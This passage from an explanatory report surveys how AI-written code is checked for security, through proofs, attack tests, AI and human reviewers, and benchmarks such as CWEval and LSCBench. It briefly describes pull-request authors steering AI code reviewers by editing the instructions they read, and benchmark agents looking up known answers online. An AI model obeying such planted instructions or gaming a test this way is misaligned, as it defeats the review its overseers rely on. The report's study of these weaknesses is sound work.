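| ESBMC proved the checked flaws absent | 8.27% |
| Time ran out | 26.99% |
| ESBMC failed with an error | 2.67% |

The figure is given as "at least 62.07% vulnerable" because the programs that ran out of time may contain more flaws. The rate was between 51% and 67% for every model tested, and all the models date from 2024 or earlier.

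"Vulnerable" here means that some input or condition breaks a property, whether or not an attacker could gain anything by it. About 28% of the violations were "buffer overflow on scanf", a warning about a C function that reads input. ESBMC gave this warning twice for the program that adds two numbers, even though reading a whole number into an integer variable can't write past the end of that variable. The danger is real when the input is long text, but the total seems to include many cases that no attacker could use. Tihanyi and colleagues acknowledge that ESBMC reports general safety problems as well as exploitable ones.

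The 8.27% of programs that passed may still contain SQL injection, command injection, weak cryptography or a design flaw, because ESBMC checks for 33 kinds of error, mostly in memory and arithmetic. Injection flaws are hard to add to these checks because proving their absence would require an exact model of how a database or browser interprets text.

To prove `read_document` secure, someone would first have to state the property that every file it opens lies inside the documents folder. They would also need a model of the file system. If that model assumes the folder doesn't change while the function runs, the secure version would pass. But on a real server, another user with access to the folder might replace a file with a link to somewhere else between the check and the `open` call. The function would then follow the link, even though the proof is correct for the model.

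In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) checked 3,500 pieces of code from seven models, using a tool made by the company they founded. The tool flagged 55.8% of the pieces, and they describe 1,055 of the findings as formally proven to be exploitable. For integer overflow, the proof shows less than that. The tool picks out a suspicious calculation and uses a solver to check whether any 32-bit number would make it overflow. Such a number nearly always exists, but that doesn't show that an attacker can supply it or that the rest of the program would let it reach the calculation.

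Proofs also guarantee nothing about code they don't cover. Ten AI agents wrote a version of zlib in Lean, a language that can check proofs, and proved that decompressing compressed data returns the original for any input under a gigabyte. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that another AI agent fuzzed this version in more than 105 million runs and found no memory errors in the verified code, but found two bugs outside the proofs. The part that reads archive files, which nobody had verified, crashed when the size listed in a file was absurd. The other bug was a memory flaw in Lean's own runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs. Proof tools can have bugs as well. Tihanyi and colleagues found and reported 17 in ESBMC while using it.

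### Why a failed attack proves little

Short suggestions often can't run on their own. If a model completes three lines in the middle of a function, the test harness has to supply the rest of the code. Supplying the wrong code can create a flaw that the real project doesn't have, or hide one that it does. Even whole files can be hard to test, as Pourleyli and colleagues found with 46 candidates that they could not test reliably.

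A test also misses any attack that the tester did not include. The faulty check in GitHub's documentation, which lets users into a neighbouring folder whose name starts with the same characters, would pass the download test above. To catch it, the tester would have to create such a folder and put a secret in it.

Whether an attack works also depends on the environment in which the code runs. Blain and Noiseux tried to exploit seven of their findings by running the code, and six attacks worked. The seventh, a path traversal, failed because Python 3.12 blocked it. The suggested code was still insecure, and an older version of Python might have allowed the attack. Similarly, an attack that needs to contact another server can't succeed in a container without network access.

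A successful attack depends less on any of this. Extracting the planted secret shows that an attacker can get it out, at least under the test conditions. Expert reviewers agreed with more than 98% of the flaws that *SmartPoC* had confirmed by running the code. The test doesn't show whether the live system can be attacked the same way or how much harm an attacker could do.

An attack can fail for many reasons other than the code being secure. All 25 web applications in the test by Oke and colleagues had a known, exploitable vulnerability. The agents could read the source code and were told the type of weakness and the affected component, but they managed a verified attack on only 10 applications. The models in the study by Gezgin and colleagues reached the flaw in 12 of 20 cases.

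A failed attack may be only weak evidence that a program is secure. Suppose 400 of 1,000 programs are vulnerable, and an attacker breaks 40% of the vulnerable programs and none of the secure ones. That leaves 840 unbroken programs, of which 240, or 29%, are vulnerable, compared with 40% at the start. If the attacker broke 90% of the vulnerable programs, only about 6% of the remaining programs would be vulnerable. A failed attack is therefore more informative when the tester has first measured how often the same attack succeeds on code with known flaws. For a single function and a familiar weakness, such as path traversal in `read_document`, a good set of attacks may well have a success rate close to 90%.

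A pass also loses value over time. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026) argues that code that withstands attacks by today's models may fail against next year's, and that an attacker may now have a stronger private model than the defender has. A project that keeps its harnesses can repeat the attacks whenever a stronger model appears.

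## Review by other AI models and by people

A reviewer, unlike a scanner or a fuzzer, can consider what the code is for and so may notice a missing permission check. Language models now review code alongside people, and researchers have measured how often each makes mistakes.

### What an AI reviewer receives and reports

The simplest AI reviewer is a language model given some code and told to look for vulnerabilities. Like a scanner, the model often needs more than that code to find them. A reviewer with access to the whole project can search for the functions that call `read_document`, find `download`, and see that the name comes from a web request.

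According to GitHub's *Application card*, Copilot code review sends a language model the changed code from a pull request, context such as the pull request's title and description, and any review instructions from the project. The model's comments appear beside the relevant lines, sometimes with replacement code. GitHub says the reviewer also analyses the rest of the repository to understand the change.

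Reviewers need some information that isn't in the code, so Claude Security, a product of the AI company Anthropic, keeps a threat model for each project. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Security*, the threat model records how the software is deployed, who can reach it and which risks the team has accepted. For example, a shop's threat model stating that customers may see only their own invoices would give the reviewer the information needed to recognise the invoice flaw. Anthropic warns that a wrong statement in a threat model can hide a vulnerability from a later scan.

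A finding from Claude Security includes the file and lines, a CWE number where one applies, a description of how an attacker would reach the flaw, and a severity rating that depends on the project. For example, an SQL injection that only logged-in users can reach is rated high if it lets them read and change data, and medium if it exposes a few harmless fields.

Some products also separate finding flaws from checking them. In the Claude Security plugin for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, one group of AI agents maps the program and looks for flaws. Other agents then review each finding independently, and the report includes only reviewed findings.

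### Claude Security and Copilot code review

Claude Security is available as a managed product and as a plugin. The managed product, in beta for large organisations, scans a whole codebase once and then new changes as they arrive. It runs on a Claude Mythos model, from Anthropic's most capable family. The plugin uses whichever models are available on the customer's account.

The plugin can also run as an automatic job on GitHub that scans each pull request, posts a review with suggested fixes, and can block the merge. In *When AI Writes the Code, Anthropic Wants AI Guarding the Merge*, Smith (December 2026) presented this as a response to coding agents that produce changes faster than traditional security reviews can handle. Anthropic promised in *Automate security reviews with Claude Code* that its earlier tool of this kind would ensure "no code reaches production without a baseline security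 review".

The documentation for the current job describes its limits more carefully. With the sample configuration, draft pull requests pass without a scan until someone marks them as ready. Pull requests from Dependabot, GitHub's tool for updating a project's outside libraries, also pass without a scan. In those cases a green tick means only that the job ran. Anthropic also advises teams to use the job only where they trust everyone who can push code, because anyone who adds text or code to the branch can steer the scan.

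Copilot code review can be influenced in a similar way. It reads its project instructions from the branch that contains the changes. GitHub presents this as a convenient way to try out new instructions, and it also lets the author of a pull request change the reviewer's instructions in that pull request. This matters little between colleagues, but it weakens the review as a defence against a hostile contributor or a manipulated coding agent.

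GitHub offers two levels of Copilot review. "Lite" typically costs between 5 cents and a dollar, and "Balanced", the default, between 25 cents and five dollars. Balanced sends complex or security-sensitive changes to a stronger model. Neither level covers files that list a project's outside libraries. By default, Copilot's approval doesn't count towards the approvals a project requires before merging, but a preview feature lets projects count it. GitHub warns that Copilot can miss problems, especially in large or complex changes, and can report problems that don't exist, and it tells customers to add a human review.

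GitHub detected more than 200 million vulnerabilities between January and October 2026, according to internal data reported in *GitHub scans the code your pull request never touched* (Pogorelec, 2026). Anthropic says over a million have been found with Claude Security since April, but *Claude Security prüft Repos jetzt im Dauerlauf* (KIberblick, 2026) notes that this number has not been independently checked. Even if both vendors' totals are right, recall and precision can't be calculated from them.

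Findings that lead to repairs are better evidence. *Claude Finds 493 Security Issues in Open-Source Code* (Ticong, 2026) reports that some of Claude's findings in 25 open-source projects led to fixes in OpenSSH, a widely used program for logging in to remote computers.

### How many flaws AI reviewers find

Early results were poor. In 2024, Ding and colleagues introduced PrimeVul, a carefully cleaned collection of real vulnerabilities. A model with an F1 score of 68% on an older collection scored 3% on PrimeVul. (F1 combines recall and precision in one number, and is high only if both are.)

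The first version of Copilot code review did little better. In *GitHub's Copilot Code Review*, Amro and Alalfi (2025) submitted deliberately vulnerable programs with hundreds of documented flaws as pull requests while the product was in preview. Copilot made fewer than 20 comments, mostly about spelling and style. On one test project it reviewed 878 files without commenting. Some of these pull requests were far larger than a programmer would normally submit, and GitHub has since rebuilt the product, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

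By 2026, models could find flaws in large, real programs. In *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection*, Neef, Jungnickel and colleagues (2026) tested six models on four plugins for WordPress, the software behind more than 40% of all websites. Each plugin had one recently published vulnerability that an attacker could exploit without logging in. The models worked as agents with access to the full source code, which was more than 300,000 lines long for two of the plugins. The researchers told the agents not to search the internet because some had looked up the answers in early trials.

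Each model received five differently worded prompts for each plugin, and everything was repeated three times, which made 60 attempts per model. An attempt succeeded if the report named the right kind of flaw in the right place.

| Model | Attempts that found the known flaw |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 48% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47% |
| Qwen 3 Coder Next | 37% |
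| Qwen 3.5 | 35% |

The free version of Semgrep found none of the four flaws, though it raised 19 other alarms. Every model found the path traversal flaw at least once, in a plugin of about 331,000 lines.

No model found the fourth flaw in any of 90 attempts. The flaw was stored cross-site scripting, in which text that one visitor submits runs as code in another visitor's browser. The plugin first makes the text safe and then edits it, which undoes the protection. Models that examined these lines classified the text as safe because of the first step. The flaw also depends on a setting that is off by default, so some models may have skipped the code as irrelevant.

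This one flaw affects the averages. Claude succeeded in 38 of 60 attempts overall (63%), but all 15 of its attempts on the fourth plugin failed. On the other three plugins, it succeeded in 38 of 45 attempts (84%). With only four flaws, another choice of plugins could have given a very different ranking.

Two of the five prompts named the type of flaw to look for, and these did better than the open-ended ones. A project could therefore run a separate review for each common type of flaw, but it is unclear how many false alarms that would create. The models reported more than 1,600 findings, and Neef and colleagues didn't have the capacity to check them all, so the models' precision is unknown. Claude tended to report several times as many findings as Gemini or GPT-5.4, which may partly explain its lead.

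Stronger models have appeared since. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) cites CyberGym, an academic test on which models' scores rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. However, CyberGym's main task gives the model a description of the flaw, which a reviewer of new code doesn't have.

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations to secure their own software. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, examined the public evidence and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws. It found that the practical gain in finding flaws, the skill a reviewer needs most, was unclear.

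### Repeated runs and votes

An AI reviewer can give different answers when it checks the same code more than once. Neef and colleagues measured how often a model gave the same result in all three runs of a prompt on a plugin. Gemini did so in 95% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 85%, Claude and MiniMax in 75%, and the two Qwen models in 50%. A consistent model can still review poorly, and Gemini scored high partly because it missed the same flaws in every run.

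The usual remedy is to run the reviewer several times and combine the results. Suppose that it reports a certain real flaw in 60% of runs and a certain false alarm in 20%, and that the runs are independent:

| The team acts on a finding if it appears in | Chance of acting on the real flaw | Chance of acting on the false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| a single run | 60% | 20% |
| any of three runs | 94% | 49% |
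| at least two of three runs | 65% | 10% |
| all three runs | 22% | 1% |

Pooling the findings raises recall but also produces more false alarms. A majority vote mostly removes false alarms. Pourleyli and colleagues used votes this way.

Neither method corrects a mistake that a model makes every time. All six models missed the fourth plugin's flaw in all 15 of their attempts, apparently because they misread the same lines, and many more runs might have had the same result.

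### Filtering a scanner's alarms

AI reviewers can also read a scanner's alarms and dismiss the false ones. Xiong and Zhang (2026) compared several ways of doing this in *Sifting the Noise*. They first ran four scanners on the OWASP Benchmark, a set of 2,740 small Java programs, of which 1,325 are secure. At least one scanner flagged 98.3% of the secure programs.

Language models then judged whether each alarm was real. Claude Sonnet 4, asked once, left 23.0% of the secure programs flagged. When the same model worked as an agent that could open files and reason in several steps, 6.3% remained flagged. The benefit of the agent software depended on the model, and DeepSeek Chat did slightly better without it.

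The filters made a more serious kind of mistake on real projects. Xiong and Zhang inspected 50 CodeQL alarms from open-source Java projects themselves and found that 31 were false and 19 were real. The counts below come from the published percentages. Some totals are smaller because a few runs seem to have produced no verdict.

| Model and agent software | False alarms removed | Real flaws dismissed |
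|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat with OpenHands | 12 of 31 | 0 of 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 with OpenHands | 21 of 31 | 2 of 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 with Aider | 23 of 30 | 4 of 19 |
| GPT-5 with OpenHands | 28 of 30 | 12 of 18 |

The study's headline result for real projects, that a filter can identify up to 93.3% of false alarms, comes from the last row. That filter also discarded two-thirds of the real flaws. A programmer who saw only the remaining alarms would have had a short and fairly accurate list, with no sign of the flaws it left out.

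Claude Sonnet 4 did better with a third agent program. On 50 alarms from C and C++ projects, in code newer than the model's training data, it removed 21 of 22 false alarms and dismissed only one of 28 real flaws. When asked once without the agent program, the model removed only 8 of the 22 false alarms. Most of the gain came from letting the model move between files and work in several steps. All these models date from 2025, and current ones may be better at removing false alarms without dismissing real flaws. A team that uses such a filter can test it on alarms known to be real and count how many it dismisses.

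### When the writer and the reviewer share a blind spot

A model that fails to detect a vulnerability when writing code may also miss it when reviewing that code. Firouzi and Ghafari examined programs that GPT-4o had already criticised and improved, and 39% were still vulnerable.

Part of the problem may be that the model reviews its code in the conversation where it wrote it, which contains its reasons for writing it that way. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) compared reviews in the original session with reviews in a fresh one. Fresh-session reviews had an F1 score of 28.6%, compared with 21.7% for a second review in the original session. They were not significantly better than a single review in the original session, which scored 27.1%. Starting a fresh session takes little effort, but the evidence that it helps is modest.

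Using a different model is the more obvious remedy. Song's follow-up, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), measured the overlap between two reviewers' findings, defined as the number of errors both found divided by the number at least one found. The test material was 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, all apparently written by Claude Opus 4.6, with 150 planted errors. The reviewers were GPT-5.4, two Gemini models and new sessions of the model that wrote the material.

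Two reviews by the model that wrote the code overlapped by 52.2%, while a review by that model and one by another model overlapped by 37% to 46%. One review by each of two models found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by the writing model. A second model therefore finds some errors that the first misses, though the two still miss many of the same ones.

It is less clear that the difference between the models helped. One review by the model that wrote the code and one by GPT-5.4 did not find significantly more problems than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 may have just been the better reviewer. The smallest Gemini model was no better at reviewing the code than the model that wrote it.

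The experiment also did not test whether models can find vulnerabilities in their own code, the case that matters most for security. It used planted general errors, such as wrong facts and missing functions. A model's own vulnerabilities come from its tendencies and gaps in knowledge, so it may miss them more often than planted errors.

There is reason to expect the overlap between different models to persist. Song cites an analysis by Kim and colleagues (2025) of more than 350 language models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one set of tests, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, and larger and more accurate models made more similar errors. Two strong models from different companies may therefore be less independent than they seem. A scanner or a working attack fails for other reasons, so it is useful alongside an AI reviewer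 even when its own recall is low.

### How far human experts agree

Most measurements of AI reviewers treat human judgment as the correct answer. Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) had to test that assumption in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, where they used a language model, GPT-5.1, to judge the security of AI-written Python programs. To validate the model's judgments, they asked two software engineers, with eight and seven years of experience, to label 50 of the programs independently. A program counted as secure if it contained no vulnerability that an attacker could exploit in the context of its task.

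The experts agreed on 33 of the 50. Some of that agreement would happen by luck, and Cohen's kappa corrects for it. One expert called 60% of the programs secure and the other 34%. If they had handed out those labels at random, they would have agreed 46.8% of the time (0.60 × 0.34 + 0.40 × 0.66). Kappa is the share of the remaining distance that they covered:

```text
kappa = (0.66 - 0.468) / (1 - 0.468) = 0.361
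```

The experts disagreed mostly because one was stricter than the other. In 15 of the 17 disputed cases, the same expert called the program secure and the other did not. One expert judged 40% of the programs insecure, and the other judged 66% insecure. Published rates of insecure AI code could differ by that much just because different people labelled the programs.

GPT-5.1 agreed with one expert on 74% of the programs and with the other on 72%, more often than the experts agreed with each other. This shows that the model's labels are about as acceptable as a human expert's, but not that they are more accurate, because a judge whose strictness lies between that of two experts will tend to agree with each of them more than they agree with each other. On the 17 programs where the experts disagreed, the model's label matched one expert's nine times and the other's eight times. On the 33 where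 they agreed, the model gave the same label in about 85% of cases and a different one for about five programs.

People agree much better on narrower questions. The two reviewers in the study by Firouzi and Ghafari reached a kappa of 0.94 when they looked for one named weakness in each program. The raters who judged the C and C++ alarms for Xiong and Zhang reached 0.725 on whether a given alarm was real. The comparison is rough because the studies used different people and different code, but it suggests that a review should ask specific questions, such as "Can a user read a file outside this folder?", which two people can settle by trying it.

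### The programmer as the last reviewer

The programmer who asks for a suggestion is usually the one who reviews it when it appears in the editor. Perry and colleagues (2022) studied how well this works in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* They gave 47 people security-related programming tasks, and some of them had an assistant built on Codex, an early OpenAI code model. One task, similar to `read_document`, was to write a function that opens files only if they are inside a permitted folder.

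Participants with the assistant wrote less secure code overall than those without it, and they were more likely to believe their code was secure. Those who trusted the assistant less and put more effort into their prompts wrote code with fewer vulnerabilities. The misplaced confidence is the more worrying result, because someone who believes the code is safe has little reason to check it again.

Another experiment, *Lost at C* (Sandoval et al., 2023), found a much smaller effect. It had 58 students write a shopping-list program in C, and those with an AI assistant produced serious security bugs at a rate no more than 10% higher than those without one. The tasks may explain part of the difference. A memory-handling mistake in C often crashes the program, which alerts the programmer, whereas code with weak encryption or a missing folder check shows no fault in ordinary use. Both experiments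 were small and used models that are now several generations old, so neither gives a reliable estimate of how programmers fare with today's assistants, which make different mistakes and write far more of the code.

The volume of code has since become a problem itself. Pogorelec reports that in a survey of 200 senior security and technology leaders by the security company ArmorCode, 40% named the amount of AI-written code awaiting human review as their main software security challenge. In a separate survey, nearly half of the respondents' organisations ran AI-written code in production.

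New Relic, which sells software for monitoring live systems, found that AI-written code caused nearly twice as many critical problems in operation as code that engineers wrote and their colleagues reviewed. Some of the difference may come from the missing review rather than from who wrote the code.

AI reviewers can increase the human workload. Anthropic used its latest models to search important software projects for six months and collected more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities. Its staff reviewed about 6,000 by hand. At that rate, the remaining 23,000 would take almost two more years, and the models would keep finding new ones. Anthropic says the bottleneck is its human capacity to validate findings.

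These results are the main argument for testing suggestions before they reach the programmer. A test run beforehand applies the same standard to the first suggestion of the day and the two-hundredth, regardless of how confident the programmer feels. It can also reject clear failures automatically, so that people review only the cases that need judgment, such as who is allowed to read an invoice.

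The user studies support only part of this argument. They show that programmers do not reliably catch insecure suggestions, but none gave programmers suggestions that had already passed a test. Programmers who trust an untested assistant too much might trust a tested one even more, and stop looking for flaws that the test cannot find.

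## Testing a code model before release

Testers can also use scanners, attacks and reviewers to grade a code model as a whole before its release. The resulting score can help a customer choose between models or a developer decide whether a new version is ready. Researchers call a fixed set of tasks with its graders a benchmark.

Testing a model this way takes six steps.

1. Choose the tasks and programming languages. A task has to leave room for a vulnerability. Sorting a list of numbers reveals little about security, but unpacking an archive that a stranger uploaded reveals a good deal.
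2. Decide whether the prompts ask for secure code.
3. Draw many answers to each task, because a model may write a secure function on one attempt and an insecure one on the next.
4. Run a functional oracle and a security oracle on every answer.
5. Compute scores from the counts.
6. Compare the scores with the previous version's, weakness by weakness.

*CWEval* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 119 short tasks in C, C++, Go, JavaScript and Python, covering 31 types of weakness. Each task description had to make clear when a value came from a user, because otherwise the insecure version might be reasonable. The description could not hint at security, even through a variable name containing "safe", and it had to be simple enough that a model could easily write working code.

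### Why the code also has to work

A `read_document` function that never returned anything would get full marks on a benchmark that tests only security. A separate functionality benchmark doesn't solve this, because a model might do well on ordinary coding puzzles and still write useless code whenever a task involves files or passwords.

Peng and colleagues found signs of this in CodeLlama-7b, a small open model that other researchers had trained to write secure code. Those researchers had measured functionality and security on separate tasks, and their training seemed to improve security without reducing functionality. On CWEval, however, the share of answers that worked fell from 31% to 15% after the training, and the share that both worked and were secure fell from 14% to 7%. By these figures, the insecure share of working answers hardly changed, falling from 55% to 52%. Peng and colleagues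 suspect that the model had learned to avoid security-sensitive operations.

### From counts to scores

Suppose a model writes *n* answers to a task, of which *p* work and *b* both work and are secure. Two scores estimate how likely a user who asks *k* times is to get at least one good answer:

```text
func@k     = mean over all tasks of  1 - C(n - p, k) / C(n, k)
func-sec@k = mean over all tasks of  1 - C(n - b, k) / C(n, k)
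```

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* answers from *n*, so the fraction is the chance that all *k* answers are bad.

For example, a model might give 10 answers to a task. Eight work, and 5 of those are also secure. A user who asks twice could get any of 45 pairs of answers. Only one pair has no working answer, so func@2, the chance that at least one answer works, is 1 − 1/45, or 0.978. Five answers are broken or insecure, and they form 10 pairs, so func-sec@2, the chance that at least one answer both works and is secure, is 1 − 10/45, or 0.778. The difference of 0.2 is the functionality-security gap.

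If the user asks only once, the scores are 0.8 and 0.5, a gap of 0.3. The gap is smaller at *k* = 2 because a second attempt gives the model another chance to write secure code. A programmer typically accepts one answer, so *k* = 1 is closest to ordinary use. A high func-sec@50 is useful only to someone who can tell which of the 50 answers is secure, which again requires a test.

Another measure, the conditional vulnerability rate, is the share of working answers that are insecure, or (*p* − *b*)/*p*. In the example it is 3/8, or 37.5%.

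### Thirty-two models on the same tasks

Santos de Moura and colleagues used CWEval to test whether newer models write safer code. They took three successive versions from each of seven families: Google's Gemini, OpenAI's GPT, and five families whose weights anyone can download (Qwen, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax). They also included smaller, cheaper "compact" models where a family offered them, for a total of 32 models. Each model answered all 119 tasks 100 times, producing 380,800 programs in total. The prompts did not mention security.

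In every family, the newest flagship wrote more code that both worked and was secure than the first one did. Every family also narrowed its gap by a statistically significant amount, either for one attempt or for 50, but none closed it. For a single attempt, the newest flagships' gaps ranged from 0.13 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.28 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The gap can hide progress, as Google's results show. The last two columns follow from the published scores.

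| Model | Works | Gap | Works and is secure | Insecure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (2024) | 69% | 31 points | 38% | 45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) | 94% | 28 points | 66% | 30% |

The gap barely moved because the newer model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, writes far more working code, and some of the extra code is insecure. But its working answers are considerably less likely to contain a vulnerability than the older model's. The conditional vulnerability rate, which is the share of working answers that are vulnerable, is therefore more useful to a programmer who accepts working answers.

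OpenAI's gap fell from about 0.30 with GPT-4o to about 0.10 with GPT-5, and was 0.13 with GPT-5.6 Sol. Downloadable models did not lag behind as a group. Compact models did not differ significantly from their flagships in 13 of 22 comparisons, and had the wider gap in eight of the other nine. In the remaining comparison, Gemini 3.7 Flash had a narrower gap than Gemini 3.1 Pro for a single attempt.

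Almost every model kept producing code with two weaknesses. The first, log injection, lets an attacker forge an entry in a program's log by submitting text that contains a line break. The second, HTTP response splitting, lets an attacker rewrite the rest of a web server's reply by inserting line breaks into its header. Removing the line breaks prevents both. GPT-5 removed them in more than half of its working answers to the response-splitting tasks, but its successor did so less often.

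Some other flaws came back after earlier versions had avoided them. In one task, a function searches a text for a term that the user supplies. Older flagship models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek used a plain text search. The newest ones treat the term as a regular expression, which allows more flexible searches but also lets an attacker submit a pattern that keeps the computer busy for a very long time. In tests for out-of-bounds reads, a memory flaw, none of GPT-4o's working code was insecure, but some of the working code from OpenAI's newest models was. Gemini 2.5 Pro almost never wrote code that allowed integer overflows, but Gemini 3.1 Pro did so at the highest rate of the newest models.

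These results for single weaknesses are fragile because several rest on only one or two tasks. The wording of a task can also determine the outcome. In the Python task on loading data from a YAML file, the prompt imports an unsafe loader, and 80% of the working answers were insecure. In JavaScript, where the usual loader is safe by default, none were. Path traversal followed a similar pattern. The C and C++ prompts for unpacking an archive include an example with no path check, and the models reproduced it. The Go prompt has no such example, and in most Go answers the model added a check.

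### Results for newer agents

The security company Endor Labs runs the Agent Security League, a benchmark that it describes in Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*. It gives coding agents real-world tasks and grades both functionality and security. Compagna (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra on Codex*, reported these results for Endor Labs in September:

| Agent and model | Functional | Secure |
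|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 36.9% |
| Codex with GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 | 73.7% | 32.4% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.6% | 20.1% |

GPT-6 Astra was a large improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol, but the difference between the two columns stayed at about 48 points because, as with Gemini, the increase in working code offset the increase in secure code.

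An earlier Endor Labs post, *OpenAI Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol*, reported different scores for the same pair, 70.9% and 23.5%, so a lead of two or three points between agents on this leaderboard means little. The jump to GPT-6 Astra is much larger.

### Functions, applications and whole projects

A model's score on a benchmark depends heavily on what code it has to write and how that code is graded. *TOSSS* (Damie, Makhanu and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 earlier benchmarks and found that most graded code with static analysis. Newer benchmarks more often grade code by attacking it.

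| Benchmark | Tasks | What the model writes | What judges security |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWEval | 119 | one self-contained function | attacks and checks on the running code |
| BaxBench | 392 | a complete web application backend | attacks on the running application |
| SecCodeBench-V2 | 98 | one function inside a project | attacks, or a panel of AI models for some flaws |
| RealSec-bench | 105 | one function in a real Java project | CodeQL, with AI models reviewing its alarms |
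| LSCBench | 450 | a function, a file or a larger part of a project | attacks on the running program |

CWEval's short functions take little compute to run and isolate the model's own tendencies, but they can't test whether the parts of a program fit together securely. BaxBench tests more of this by having the model write the server side of a whole web application. According to Santos de Moura and colleagues, BaxBench's attacks succeeded against around half of the applications that worked.

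The SecCodeBench-V2 benchmark is built from vulnerabilities that programmers at the Chinese technology company Alibaba wrote. Security experts removed the sensitive details and rebuilt each case as a small project with one function missing or faulty (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *SecCodeBench-V2 Technical Report*). If a model's code fails the functional tests, the benchmark sends the model the error messages and lets it try again, up to three times by default. Only code that passes goes on to the security tests. The score therefore reflects a model that has had some help with debugging. This is closer to how people use models, but the score isn't comparable with one based on first attempts.

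One published example is a Go function that measures network delay by running the `ping` command. The security tests try to inject a second command that creates a file, then check whether the file exists. Functional tests need as much care as security tests, but the ones here are much weaker. They check only that `ping` ran and that the reported delay is neither negative nor too long, so a function that ran `ping` and always reported zero would pass.

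Chen and colleagues also weight the cases by severity, counting a critical vulnerability four times as much as a medium one and a high-severity one twice as much as a medium one. Critical cases make up 35% of the benchmark but 55% of each score. These weights are sensible for a company worried about serious attacks, though different weights could change the models' ranking.

RealSec-bench counts all tasks equally, but some types of flaw have far more tasks than others. To build it, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (*RealSec-bench*, 2026) searched popular Java projects with CodeQL and kept 105 functions whose flaws human experts had confirmed. Log injection accounts for 56.2% of them. Path traversal and command injection have only one task each, so the benchmark barely tests for either. A developer could raise a model's score substantially by training it to clean log entries, without making it safer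 in any other respect.

RealSec-bench's security judgments are also one-sided, because AI models review CodeQL's alarms but not the code it passed. In a check on 89 alarms, this review raised the share that were real flaws from 45% to 82% and kept 98% of the real flaws among them. But any flawed code that CodeQL passed counts as secure. Even so, none of the five models tested, all from 2025 or earlier, exceeded 8% on the combined score. Getting code to work was the larger obstacle, and the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, managed it on only 16% of first attempts.

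### What the largest of these tests found

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) introduced LSCBench, which turns each of 150 real vulnerabilities into three tasks. The agent has to fill in the missing function, rewrite the whole file, or rebuild a larger part of the project. The instructions describe what the code should do but never mention security.

Six agents completed between 73.6% and 91.3% of the tasks. The best, Claude Fable 5, wrote working, secure code for 25.1% of the tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so for 24.7%, two tasks fewer. These rates are far below any in CWEval's recent results, partly because Wu and colleagues chose hard cases. Every task covers code in which professional programmers had already made a security mistake, and the researchers favoured large projects and long fixes.

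For GPT-5.6 Sol, three benchmarks give three very different gaps:

| Benchmark | Functionality-security gap |
|---|---|
| CWEval | 13 points |
| Agent Security League, with Codex | 47.5 points |
| LSCBench, with Codex | 64.4 points |

Each of these scores depends on the benchmark's tasks, so none is the true rate at which the model writes insecure code. A score is useful for comparing models on the same benchmark, but much less useful for predicting how many vulnerabilities a team will find in its own project.

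The results of individual tasks are more useful than the total. One task was to rebuild a service that runs the system's `mount` command with values from a database. Four agents passed the values as a list of separate arguments, which prevents command injection. Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi K3 joined them into a single line of text for the system's command interpreter, and the injection attack worked. All six versions passed the functional tests.

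In another task, Kimi K3 wrote 33 checks for a program that imports configuration files. It also found and fixed a problem with damaged archives. But none of its checks used a hostile file, and all four hidden attacks succeeded.

The agents did best on memory safety, with 34% of attempts working and secure, and worst on information exposure, where the figure was 0.7%. Wu and colleagues attribute the gap to what each defence requires. A careful programmer adds a bounds check out of habit, but which data to withhold depends on policy, as with the shop's invoices. The instructions did not include that policy, so it's debatable how much of the failure is due to the model, though a good human programmer might have asked for it.

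### Asking for secure code

Testing a model with prompts that don't mention security shows how secure its code is by default, while mentioning security in the prompt gives a result closer to what the model can do. Both results are useful, and they can differ widely.

Wu and colleagues reran four of their agents with one added sentence asking for code that was secure and free of plausible vulnerabilities. GPT-5.6 Sol's combined score rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, and it completed almost as many tasks as before. Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.3 gained about 16 points each, and DeepSeek V4 Pro gained one. The first three could evidently avoid many of the flaws but hadn't done so without being asked.

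The effect was smaller in earlier models. When Peng and colleagues told models that their code should be secure, single-attempt scores for code that was both working and secure rose by about four points for GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku and fell by almost three for Llama 3.1 70B. Wang and colleagues found that a list of security guidelines helped some models and made others write code that didn't compile. SecCodeBench-V2 tests each case with and without a hint, and weights the versions without a hint four times as heavily.

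If a developer publishes only the score a model gets when prompts remind it to write secure code, the model will look safer than it is for the many users who never include that reminder.

### Veracode's 56%

Companies are perhaps most likely to see a figure of this kind from Veracode, which sells security testing. Its *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) reported an average security pass rate of 56% across more than 100 models and concluded that progress had stalled.

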